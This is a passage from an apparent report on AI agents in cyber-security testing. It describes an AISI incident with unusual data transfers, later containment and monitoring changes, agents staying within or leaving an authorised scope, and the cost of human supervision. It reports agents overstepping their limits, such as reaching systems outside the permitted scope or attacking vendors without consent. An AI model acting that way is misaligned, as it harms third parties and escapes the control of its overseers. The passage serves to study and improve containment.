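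AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Its security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers, and contained it within about an hour. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and a review of how it designs tests. AISI was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

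No agent left the authorised scope in the university study, but that is only slightly reassuring because just five agents did substantial work. If each had an 8 per cent chance of leaving the scope, there would still be about a 65 per cent chance that all five stayed within it. Those agents also ran on older models, and a person watched them and could stop the agent, shut down its machine or cut its connection.

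On a live network, an agent can easily reach a system that the network's owner has no right to include in the test. When Reuters asked the engine manufacturer Cummins about the Cairn campaign, the company said that a third-party vendor operated the website in question. An agent testing Cummins with the company's permission could have attacked that vendor without its consent. Firm limits on the agent's connections would prevent some of these mistakes, and constant human supervision might catch others. But at $60 an hour, supervising a whole GPT-6.2 Astra run of typical length on Zero Energy would cost about $920, more than five times the $168 in model fees.
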